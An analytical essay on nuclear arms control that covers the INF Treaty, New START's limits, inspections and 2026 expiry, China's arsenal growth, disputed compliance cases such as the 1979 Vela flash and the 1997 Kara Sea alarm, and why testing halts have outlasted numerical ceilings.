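If the American account is correct, Russia broke the treaty's ban on flight tests about 20 years after the treaty took effect and its ban on deployment after 28 years, while the treaty was still in force.

The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile on 18 August 2019, 16 days after it withdrew, and a ballistic missile that December. The fact that it did not send the Typhon launcher abroad until 2024 is weak evidence of restraint, because it had no missiles of the banned class ready when the treaty ended. In March 2019 the Pentagon expected to need about 18 months to field a cruise missile and at least five years to field a ballistic one. Unlike in the 1980s, the Pentagon planned only conventional versions of its new missiles, and NATO said in 2019 that it had no intention of placing new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

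The Russian moratorium officially lasted six years, but it did not require Russia to give up missiles it had already deployed. Russia also used the Oreshnik in combat nine months before the moratorium ended.

### A ceiling of zero that lasted 31 years

The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, longer than any other nuclear ceiling. The ABM Treaty lasted almost as long, but none of the others lasted more than 15 years. The INF Treaty had no expiry date, and because its limit was zero, the parties had no totals to dispute. Its duration makes it hard to argue that ceilings are inherently short-lived.

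Both countries could also do without the banned missiles for a long time. At Senate hearings in 1988, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci acknowledged that the Soviet Union could aim its long-range missiles at Europe instead, and that the United States could retarget its own weapons. The 1963 test ban had similarly left underground testing as a substitute. The missile ban became a greater disadvantage as other countries acquired medium-range missiles and as such missiles became accurate enough to be useful with conventional warheads.

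The ban on flight tests made the INF Treaty partly an event ban, and American intelligence detected the flights. But a long flight was legal if the missile was meant for a ship and illegal if it was meant for a truck, and a government could conceal the intended launcher for years. A treaty that also covered cruise missiles on ships and aircraft would have made any test beyond 500 kilometres a violation. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union proposed including American sea-launched cruise missiles, but the final treaty left them out.

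## New START: limits, suspension and expiry, 2010 to 2026

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired, and it took effect in February 2011. The two countries had seven years to meet its limits, and both announced in February 2018 that they had done so.

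### Three limits and what they left out

Article II of the *New START Treaty* allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not. The last limit was meant to stop either country from keeping hundreds of empty silos or submarine tubes that it could fill in a crisis. Within these limits, each country could choose its own mix of weapons.

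New START counted each bomber as one warhead and did not count the weapons stored for it. In September 2022 the United States declared 1,420 warheads. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at Middlebury College, lists 396 land-based missiles, 220 submarine missiles and 43 bombers for that date in *The 700 Club* (2026). The land-based missiles carried one warhead each, so together with the bombers they accounted for 439. The other 981 were on submarines, about 4.5 per missile.

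| Date | Country | Deployed warheads | Deployed missiles and bombers | All launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Both | 1,550 | 700 | 800 |
| February 2018 | United States | 1,350 | 652 | 800 |
| February 2018 | Russia | 1,444 | 527 | 779 |
| September 2022 | United States | 1,420 | 659 | 800 |
| September 2022 | Russia | 1,549 | 540 | 759 |

The 2018 figures come from the Arms Control Association. By 2022 Russia was one warhead below the limit, and the United States had exactly as many launchers and bombers as the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists thinks Russia had taken warheads off several types of missile to comply. The treaty therefore constrained both countries, Russia through the limit on warheads and the United States through the limit on launchers and bombers.

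### Counting warheads on site

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year to check what the other had declared. Ten took place at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors picked one missile at short notice, counted its re-entry vehicles and compared the result with the number the host had declared. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The other eight were for weapons and launchers that were not deployed. The negotiators also agreed on what equipment inspectors could bring, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to *Nukes Without Limits*, a set of expert interviews from the Council on Foreign Relations.

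Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its nearly 500 missiles, and inspectors chose ten missiles a year to check at random. The chance that all ten checks would miss the overloaded missiles is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Over five years and 50 checks, it falls to half a per cent. Inspections could not have caught one or two extra warheads, but a large, lasting violation would have carried a serious risk of detection.

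The countries also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, and each side notified the other when it moved one. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law, lists 328 inspections, 42 data exchanges and 25,449 notifications up to February 2023, or about six notifications a day for 12 years. By February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections, the maximum for seven years.

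### Suspension without withdrawal

The inspections stopped in March 2020, when both governments agreed to a pause because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into talks, failed, and then offered Russia a short extension if it accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures. Russia refused. President Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed with Putin on the full five-year extension two days before the deadline.

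In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States decided to end the pause in inspections. On 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its sites from inspection, and argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The American government denied that anything prevented them from coming. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, four days before it was due to start. In January 2023 the State Department concluded that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing both inspections and the commission meeting.

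On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation but not withdrawing. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that Putin would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid. The United States withheld its own data in March and stopped its daily notifications in June, although it published its totals voluntarily in May.

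Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches. It seems to have stayed within the limits, or very nearly. The United States reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but found no large-scale activity above the limits. Without inspections, it based this finding on satellites and other national technical means. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads two years earlier, so it could have exceeded the limit by loading a single missile.

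The limits on numbers lasted three years longer than Russia's participation in the treaty, during the worst crisis in U.S.-Russian relations since the Cold War. Keeping to them was easy because both countries had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's totals.

### The unanswered offer

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed keeping to the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The proposal did not include inspections. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally answered. Lewis thinks the silence offended Russian officials more than a refusal would have. Secretary of State Marco Rubio came closest to a reply on 4 February 2026, when he called it "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (Sobhan 2026, *New START*).

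The treaty expired the next day. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. DiNanno complained that New START had not covered Russia's tactical nuclear weapons. Russia has many more of these shorter-range weapons than the United States. American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed an informal understanding to respect the limits for six months. According to Liang, Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not.

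### How the expiry date worked

New START expired without either government acting, whereas the INF and ABM treaties stayed in force until a government withdrew. New START allowed only one extension, and once the United States and Russia used it in 2021, the final expiry date was fixed. To keep legally binding limits after that date, they would have had to ratify a new treaty or an amendment, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

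This difference probably decided when New START ended. Either country could have withdrawn on three months' notice. Russia suspended the treaty and Trump called it badly negotiated, but neither country gave notice. With no end date, New START would probably still have been in force after February 2026, though without inspections.

When SALT I expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union issued separate statements that they would keep to its limits. Russia offered a similar arrangement in 2026 and the United States did not accept it, so the expiry date does not explain why nothing replaced New START. When a treaty expires, governments have to decide again whether they want a limit, and by 2026 many American officials doubted that they did. They would have had the same doubts about a permanent treaty, but to end it they would have had to withdraw and take the blame.

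Governments accept end dates because it is easier to promise not to build weapons for ten years than forever, particularly when nobody knows what weapons other countries will eventually have. But a deadline also gives leverage to whichever government cares less about renewal. The first Trump administration tried to use that leverage in 2020 and nearly lost the treaty five years before it expired.

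### Why a third arsenal upsets a limit for two

New START gave the United States and Russia the same numbers. Suppose American planners want as many warheads as Russia and China have together, while Russian planners insist on equality with the United States:

United States = Russia + China

Russia = United States

Both can be true only if China has no warheads. While China had very few, the United States could ignore the difference. In 2021 researchers found about 330 new missile silos in three fields in central and western China. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that China had more than 600 warheads, and Lewis expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection of 1,500 by 2035 and call two-party limits "structurally inadequate". That projection covers China's whole arsenal, while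 New START's limit of 1,550 covered only deployed warheads, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

New silos also add targets. If American planners wanted to aim two warheads at each of the 330, they would need 660, more than two-fifths of New START's warhead limit. Greg Weaver concludes in *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two Nuclear Peer* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024) that the United States may need more deployed warheads to deter Russia and China at the same time. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed by CFR, wants a "modest" increase because of the growing number of targets in China. A Biden administration official said in June 2024 that the country might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years, but the administration's new nuclear strategy that year did not order an increase.

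This reasoning depends on wanting to destroy Chinese missiles before launch, which takes more warheads whenever China digs more silos. A country that only wants to be able to retaliate needs enough weapons that would survive an attack, and American submarines at sea are very hard to find. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, also objects in the same interviews that if the United States adds warheads, Russia and China can add some too, and "you're back with the same problem that you started with".

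China has its own reasons to refuse a three-way limit. The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, counting those in storage, and American officials put Russia's total at about 4,600, compared with China's 600. A freeze at today's numbers would make China's inferiority permanent, as the naval ratio of 1922 did for Japan. An equal limit of 600 would require the United States and Russia to give up more than four-fifths of their warheads, while one at the American level would let China expand its arsenal to six times its present size, which the United States would not want. China also has more to lose from inspections, because a smaller force depends more on keeping its location secret.

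Chinese officials say that the United States and Russia have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut their arsenals first. In November 2026 Trump said that when he asked them to stop building weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American ones, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do.

China's build-up explains the American silence on Putin's 2025 offer better than it explains the treaty's earlier decline. Russia stopped inspections and suspended its participation because of the war in Ukraine and its quarrel with the United States. China's build-up does not fully explain the silence either, since Putin's offer required nothing of China and would have lasted only a year. At the pace Lewis expects, China would have added roughly 100 warheads in that time. Trump told an interviewer in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China. The United States could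 have accepted the offer at little military risk, and the most likely reason it did not is that some officials wanted to be free to deploy more.

### Forces since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament six days after the expiry that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Neither government has announced loading extra warheads. In November, Lewis still wrote that China's growth would eventually lead the United States to do so.

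The legal limits have ended, but nobody outside the two governments can say whether Russia and the United States are still showing restraint. Russia has not declared its totals since September 2022, and satellites cannot show how many warheads a submarine carries. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded just after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) thought that American submarines might leave port with more warheads and that Russia would not know.

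The table gives estimates by the Federation of American Scientists of how many warheads each country could add.

| Weapon | United States | Russia | American loading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 | Long; refilling 50 empty silos alone would take several years |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |

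If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed forces would nearly double. The federation considers this highly unlikely. A fully loaded missile leaves commanders fewer options, because they cannot fire only some of its warheads. Adding warheads would also compete for staff and money with new American missiles and submarines that are already late.

A law of July 2025 provided $62 million to reopen the four launch tubes that the US navy closed on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines to comply with New START. Reopening all 56 tubes would add to the 800 launchers and bombers the United States declared in 2022, bringing the total to 856, which is over the old limit.

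The treaty's expiry also immediately ended each country's promise not to interfere with the satellites the other used to monitor compliance. If an early-warning satellite fails now, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates will widen from narrow figures into ranges. Commanders will then ask for more weapons as a precaution.

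Diplomacy produced nothing for most of the year. In July Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the United States had chosen an arms race, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. On 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, another Russian newspaper, Kommersant, reported that the two governments were holding no talks on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

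### Shenzhen and a ceiling of 700

The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026 contains only two sentences on nuclear weapons. In one, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated a January 2022 statement by the five major powers that a nuclear war must never be fought. In the other, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball was unimpressed, noting in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the five powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

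One hint of movement was that Xi's published statement left out China's usual position that it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This is only slight evidence of a new policy, because the omission was from a single speech.

Two days after the summit, Lewis suggested that the dialogue discuss a political pledge without inspections. Each president would state that his country will have no more than 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers as long as the other two countries do the same. Each country would only have to declare which of its weapons count. The table gives Lewis's totals, with the difference from 700 in the last column.

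| Deployed forces | ICBMs | SLBMs | Heavy bombers | Total | Room below 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (September 2022) | 396 | 220 | 43 | 659 | 41 |
| Russia (September 2022) | 310 | About 160 | Up to 70 | 540 | 160 |
| China (2025) | 400 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 492 | About 208 |
| China, if every launcher is loaded | 550 | Up to 72 | About 20 | About 642 | About 58 |

The American and Russian totals are the last the two countries exchanged. The Chinese ICBM figures come from the Pentagon, and Lewis estimated the numbers of submarine missiles and bombers himself.

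The proposal counts delivery vehicles instead of warheads. The United States has six times as many warheads as China but only about a third more delivery vehicles, so a single limit can fit the United States, Russia and China without requiring any of them to dismantle anything. The limit would still restrict expansion. If the United States reopened its 56 closed submarine tubes and put a missile in each, it would have 715 delivery vehicles and exceed the limit.

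Lewis acknowledges that the pledge would not stop China from catching up in warheads, because China could put several on each missile, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under SALT I. He also says the New START rules fit China's H-6N bomber and its empty silos awkwardly. Satellite images can show how many silos there are more easily than which ones hold missiles. For now this hardly matters, because China would be under 700 even with every silo full, but it would start to matter if China built another 60 or so silos.

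Lewis's main argument is that governments find it hard to take missiles and bombers out of their long-term plans once they have added them. A rough limit now might delay decisions to add more while the three countries talk. The White House proposed something similar in 2009, when START I was about to expire: a short political pledge not to build beyond the treaty's limits. Russia refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could have let foreign inspectors in. Lewis's version needs no inspectors, so that objection would not apply.

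Kimball wants a broader freeze that includes Britain and France, with all five countries promising not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. That would close the largest gap in Lewis's proposal, but without inspections no country could check whether the others were adding warheads.

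## Clear events and contested counts in compliance disputes

A dispute over cheating can stall on whether something happened, who did it, or whether the rule forbids it. The United States, for example, detected flights of Russia's 9M729 missile years before it could show that the INF Treaty forbade them. Accusations of illegal testing raise the same three questions, which complicates the argument that test bans should outlast ceilings because an explosion seems easier to judge than a number.

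### The flash of September 1979

On the night of 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash in the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air gives off two peaks of light because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball behind hot, opaque air. President Carter wrote in his diary that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing" (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*).

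The 1963 treaty, which Israel and South Africa had both joined, clearly forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. But the satellite was more than two years past its design lifetime, and the signal had some unusual features. Air force planes found no radioactive debris, seismic records showed no sign of an explosion, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater turned out to be wrong.

In October a panel of scientists working for the CIA concluded that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed eight other scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT. This panel decided that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear event" and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite or reflected sunlight into its sensors. One of its members, the physicist Richard Garwin, had offered two-to-one odds in favour of an explosion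 before he joined. In 1980 the Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds from that day to South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said the sounds were typical of nuclear explosions at sea and called the Ruina report a "whitewash".

Carter had reason to prefer an innocent explanation for the flash, because if Israel had tested, he might have had to impose sanctions on it six months after it signed a peace treaty with Egypt. We can't infer the cause of the flash from his motives. By February 1980 he was writing of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested.

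Later research has favoured an explosion. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, Wright and De Geer (2017) found that a meteoroid collision was a much less likely explanation than the Ruina panel had assumed, because most of the debris would have flown out of the sensors' view. Burr and Cohen also think it was a test, most likely an Israeli one, though Space.com's *The Vela Incident* still treats the question as open. A test is now the best explanation, but nobody has proved who carried it out. That uncertainty probably helped the 1963 treaty, because no government had to decide how to punish a violation.

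### A false alarm in the Kara Sea

On 18 August 1997 the CIA warned senior American officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya two days earlier. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith 1997), a Washington Post investigation, describes how this mistake happened. Satellite photographs had shown Russian technicians lowering equipment into the ground and running cables to nearby buildings, as had been done before Soviet tests. Then seismic stations detected a small event at about five in the morning, which matched the punctual timing of past tests.

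CIA analysts discarded the readings from two stations they considered badly calibrated. They concluded that the event had probably happened at sea but could have been at the test site. The alert left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the administration later spoke publicly of an event with "explosive characteristics". Russia's atomic energy minister called it "an ordinary earthquake", according to the Arms Control Association. The dispute mattered because the American law against testing depended partly on Russia's continued restraint.

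Within about an hour, computers at a monitoring centre in Virginia, a prototype for the one now in Vienna, had correctly located the event under the Kara Sea. Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) puts the event 130 kilometres from the test site.

Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, explained why the event was an earthquake. Shear waves travel more slowly than compressional waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. At a station in Finland, that gap was eight seconds longer than for the last Soviet test, which put the source about 80 kilometres farther away. The compressional waves were also weak relative to the shear waves, the opposite of what an explosion produces. A smaller shock followed four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. The water there was about 400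 metres deep, so a secret test would have required a huge drilling operation.

The nearest station in the monitoring network was out of service that day, and the Finnish station that Richards and Kim used was not part of the network. The government was slower than the outside seismologists to accept the evidence. In November, the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) stated that the event was not nuclear but left open whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion.

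The CIA also confirmed that Russia had carried out weapons experiments at the site that week, which Moscow said involved no nuclear fission. Seismologists could show that the earthquake was not a test, but not whether the experiments had stayed subcritical. The United States had run similar experiments in Nevada that summer, after rejecting a proposal to let international observers watch. A Pentagon official called the idea "not prudent".

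### Fifty-six submarine tubes

In the longest-running dispute over New START's numbers, both governments agreed on what the United States had done. To get under the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, it converted 56 submarine launch tubes by removing the gas generators that push a missile out and bolting the covers shut, as Podvig explains in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START controversies* (2018). It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and stopped counting both the tubes and the bombers.

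Russia objected that the United States could reverse the work. TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that Russia could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were unfit for nuclear use. Russia also complained about four training silos, which START I had counted. The first row of the table is the total the United States declared in February 2018.

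| Launchers and bombers | American count | Russian count |
|---|---|---|
| Declared by the United States | 800 | 800 |
| Converted submarine tubes | 0 | 56 |
| Converted B-52H bombers | 0 | 41 |
| Training silos | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 800 | 901 |

Each total is right under its own reading of the treaty. The treaty's protocol let a party stop counting a launcher once it was "incapable" of firing a missile, and listed removing the gas generators as one acceptable method. It did not require the change to be permanent. The United States had shown Russia the converted tubes and bombers, and Russian inspectors could return to check that nobody had changed them back. The United States left out the training silos because they could not launch anything.

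The Russian reading relies on another clause, which required conversions that the other side could confirm. Russia argued that a tube the navy could reopen was an empty launcher, and that the limit of 800 existed to cover empty launchers. Podvig first thought Russia probably had a point, but considered it weaker after a reader sent him the list of approved methods. The American reading fits the text better, though the Russian one fits the purpose of the limit. Congress's decision in 2025 to pay for reopening the tubes confirms that the conversion was reversible. But the work could begin only after 1 March 2026, by which time the treaty had expired, and the Federation of American Scientists expects it to take months or years.

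In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they never issued one. Russia still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. Reuters' *Russia raises concerns over US implementation of arms control treaty* reports a later complaint that the United States was over the limit. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of a "material breach" in February 2023, the month Russia suspended the treaty. The disputed tubes and bombers were the same as in 2018, but relations had become much worse. The contested count gave Russia a grievance to cite, but it was probably not why Russia suspended the treaty.

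### How much an alarm proves

The Kara Sea alarm came from a system that rarely makes such mistakes. Even so, most of a good system's alarms can be false if violations are rare enough. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a state breaks a rule. Its rival's monitors detect 90 per cent of violations, but they also raise an alarm in 5 per cent of the years when the state complies. The chance that an alarm reflects a real violation is

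(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the chance of a violation, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. With these invented figures, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67 per cent. The table shows what happens over 1,000 years of monitoring, and then repeats the calculation for a violation that is ten times rarer.

| Case | Violations | Violations detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
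|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of violation | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% chance of violation | 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 1% chance, more cautious monitors | 10 | 6 | About 10 | 38% |

The sensors are equally accurate in the first two rows, but in the second an alarm is far more likely to be false than true. In the last row, the monitors require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. This makes their alarms more believable by cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, but it also cuts the share of violations they detect to 60 per cent.

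Smith reports that the test ban's monitoring system would have to sort through about 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 20 false alarms a year. Even in a year with one secret test, each alarm would have less than a 5 per cent chance of being that test.

Independent evidence helps a great deal. If a separate type of sensor with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the 15 per cent in the second row would rise to 77 per cent. Investigators never found radioactive debris to back up the Vela flash, and the Naval Research Laboratory's report on the underwater sounds was still secret in 2016. In 1997 the activity on Novaya Zemlya made a test more likely, so the analysts were right to take the signal seriously, but that activity did not justify moving the event's estimated location from the sea to the land.

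The same arithmetic applies to ceilings, but a false alarm about a test can do more harm. Overestimating a rival's force by five warheads out of 1,550 has little consequence, while analysts who report an explosion that never took place accuse a state of breaking the ban outright.

### Who decides what is adequate

A government cannot tell from the table whether to prefer the sensitive monitors or the cautious ones. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher makes a broader version of this point in her history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises. Scientists can measure detection limits and false-alarm rates, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and they can also exploit the uncertainty. In the debate over a complete test ban, both sides had some technical basis for their arguments. Opponents assumed that a cheat could easily muffle an explosion in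 a cavity, while supporters stressed how hard that would be and how badly it could go wrong.

The reaction to the Kara Sea event supports Gallagher's argument. Richards and Kim thought the event demonstrated "excellent capability" to monitor the Russian site, yet critics of the CTBT cited it as a reason to doubt that anyone could verify the treaty. A White House official said the confusion was an argument for the treaty, which provides for on-site inspections.

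Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see a deeper obstacle than politics at home. Inspectors who can confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for delay, the two can make a deal without inspections if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period is λ, and *G* is what the cheat gains from success. An attempt costs *k*, and the two sides together save *S* by having a deal. The chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded is τ. If λ is 0.2, *G* is 20, *k* is 1 and *S* is 5, the rival has to notice at least half of such attempts. If *G* rises to 25, it has to notice at least three-quarters.

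Inspections raise τ, but they also reveal secrets. A deal that needs inspections is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the rival would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. The later *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better sensors do not necessarily help, because they may reveal more secrets as well as more cheating.

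Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this pattern well. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. But the naval treaties needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the work. In the 1990s, Iraq kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him.

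Russia made a similar argument in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), which called American requests for inspections "openly cynical" because Ukraine had tried to strike the bases in question, allegedly with American help. The argument suited a government that wanted to put pressure on Washington, but the fear behind it was not absurd.

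Coe and Vaynman also answer Gallagher, arguing that domestic opponents can block agreements only because governments refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them. That is plausible for the failure to ban underground tests in 1963, but it does not fit the Kara Sea dispute. Locating the earthquake required no access to Russian secrets, yet American officials still argued about it for more than two months. Coe and Vaynman's model also cannot describe this dispute, because it allows for unnoticed violations but not for false alarms.

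### Large explosions and small ones

Compliance with a ban on large underground explosions is easier to judge than compliance with most numerical limits. The seismic waves show that the event was not an earthquake, the location shows whose territory it happened on, and no government claims that the rule allows it. Richards and Kim estimated that monitors could identify events near Novaya Zemlya down to magnitude 3, which they equated with about 50 tonnes of TNT exploding in close contact with rock, or a few kilotons in a very large cavity.

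Warhead counts are less clear. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* (2023) concluded that the United States and Russia could probably still monitor each other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence after inspections ended, but would become less and less sure about warheads. Some limits are therefore easier to check than others, just as a limit on battleships was easier to check than a ban on very small explosions.

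The advantage of an event ban disappears at the smallest yields. Outsiders could not tell from seismic signals what Russia did in its tunnels in 1997, and they had the same problem with the alleged Chinese test of 2020. Even with a full account of the Russian activity, Washington and Moscow might still have disagreed about whether the rule forbade it. Instruments inside the tunnels could help, but the nuclear powers have not yet agreed on a way to protect secrets from them, as covers hid the design of re-entry vehicles from New START's inspectors.

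## Why the testing halt has outlasted the ceilings: the explanations compared

One possible reason the halt in testing has outlasted most arsenal ceilings is that it is easier to tell whether a country has set off a large explosion than how many warheads it has. There are at least six other possible reasons. How large a difference there is to explain depends on how one measures the halt.

### Thirty-four years against thirty-one and thirty

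The United States has gone 34 years without a nuclear test. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years and the ABM Treaty for almost 30, so the American halt has lasted only three to five years longer than the two longest-lived ceilings. The halt by all five major powers began later, with China's last test in July 1996. It has lasted a few months longer than the ABM Treaty did and will not outlast the INF Treaty until the autumn of 2027.

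| Rule | Text in force | Openly kept | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing halt, from 1992 | No treaty in force | 34 years so far | Has survived foreign tests and, so far, Trump's 2025 order |
| Five-power testing halt, from 1996 | No treaty in force | 30 years so far | The same |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 63 years so far | 63 years so far | Survived the unexplained flash of 1979 |
| INF Treaty | 31 years | 31 years | Ended in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 |
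| ABM Treaty | 30 years | 30 years | Survived the Krasnoyarsk radar; ended when the US wanted a national defence |
| START I | 15 years | 15 years | Survived the end of the ABM Treaty; expired |
| New START | 15 years | 15 years | Limits survived Russia's suspension; expired |
| SALT I | 5 years | About 13 years | Survived its own expiry |
| SALT II | Never | About 7 years | Survived the invasion of Afghanistan; ended when it began to cost the US weapons |
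| Testing moratorium of 1958 | No treaty | Under 3 years | Survived French tests; ended when the Soviet Union resumed |

Secret violations would shorten some of these records. If the American account of the 9M729 is right, Russia kept the INF Treaty's ban on flight tests for only about 20 years. By the same standard, if the American accusations about very small nuclear explosions are also right, Russia's nuclear testing halt lasted less than 29 years and China's just under 24.

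The United States and Russia may also still be keeping to New START's limits after the treaty's end. In November 2026, Lewis estimated that each still had fewer delivery vehicles than the old limit of 700, although the latest official totals date from September 2022. But staying under a limit doesn't always show restraint. Both countries are also far below START I's limit of 1,600 because they no longer want that many.

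The testing halt has therefore far outlasted only the four agreements on long-range forces, which governments kept for seven to 15 years. The INF and ABM treaties were also ceilings, and they lasted about as long as the halt has so far.

### Seven explanations and eleven rules

Governments may keep a rule longer if they have a cheap substitute for what it forbids, if a breach would be obvious, or if the public finds the forbidden thing repugnant. A rule may also last longer if it has many parties, if it has no end date, or if its value does not depend on how many weapons other states have or how good their missile defences are.

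The table below combines the two overlapping testing halts and adds two non-nuclear agreements, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, took effect in 1975 and is still in force. It counts here as a failure because the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it, as Russia acknowledged in 1992.

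"Yes" means the rule had the feature. A tick means the explanation correctly predicts the outcome, because the rule either had the feature and lasted or lacked it and did not last. No rule ended between 16 and 29 years after it began, so any cutoff in that range for counting a rule as having lasted gives the same result.

| Rule | Lasted? | Cheap substitute | Clear line | Public stigma | Many parties | No end date | Independent of others' arsenals | Independent of missile defence |
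|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing halt since 1996 | Yes | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | Yes ✓ | No ✗ | Yes ✓ | No ✗ | Yes ✓ |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | No ✗ | Yes ✓ | No ✗ | No ✗ | Yes ✓ | No ✗ | No ✗ |
| Moratorium of 1958 | No | No ✓ | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | Yes ✗ |
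| Washington Naval Treaty | No | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | No ✓ | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | Yes ✗ |
| SALT I | No | Yes ✗ | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ |
| SALT II | No | Yes ✗ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ |
| START I | No | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ | No ✓ |
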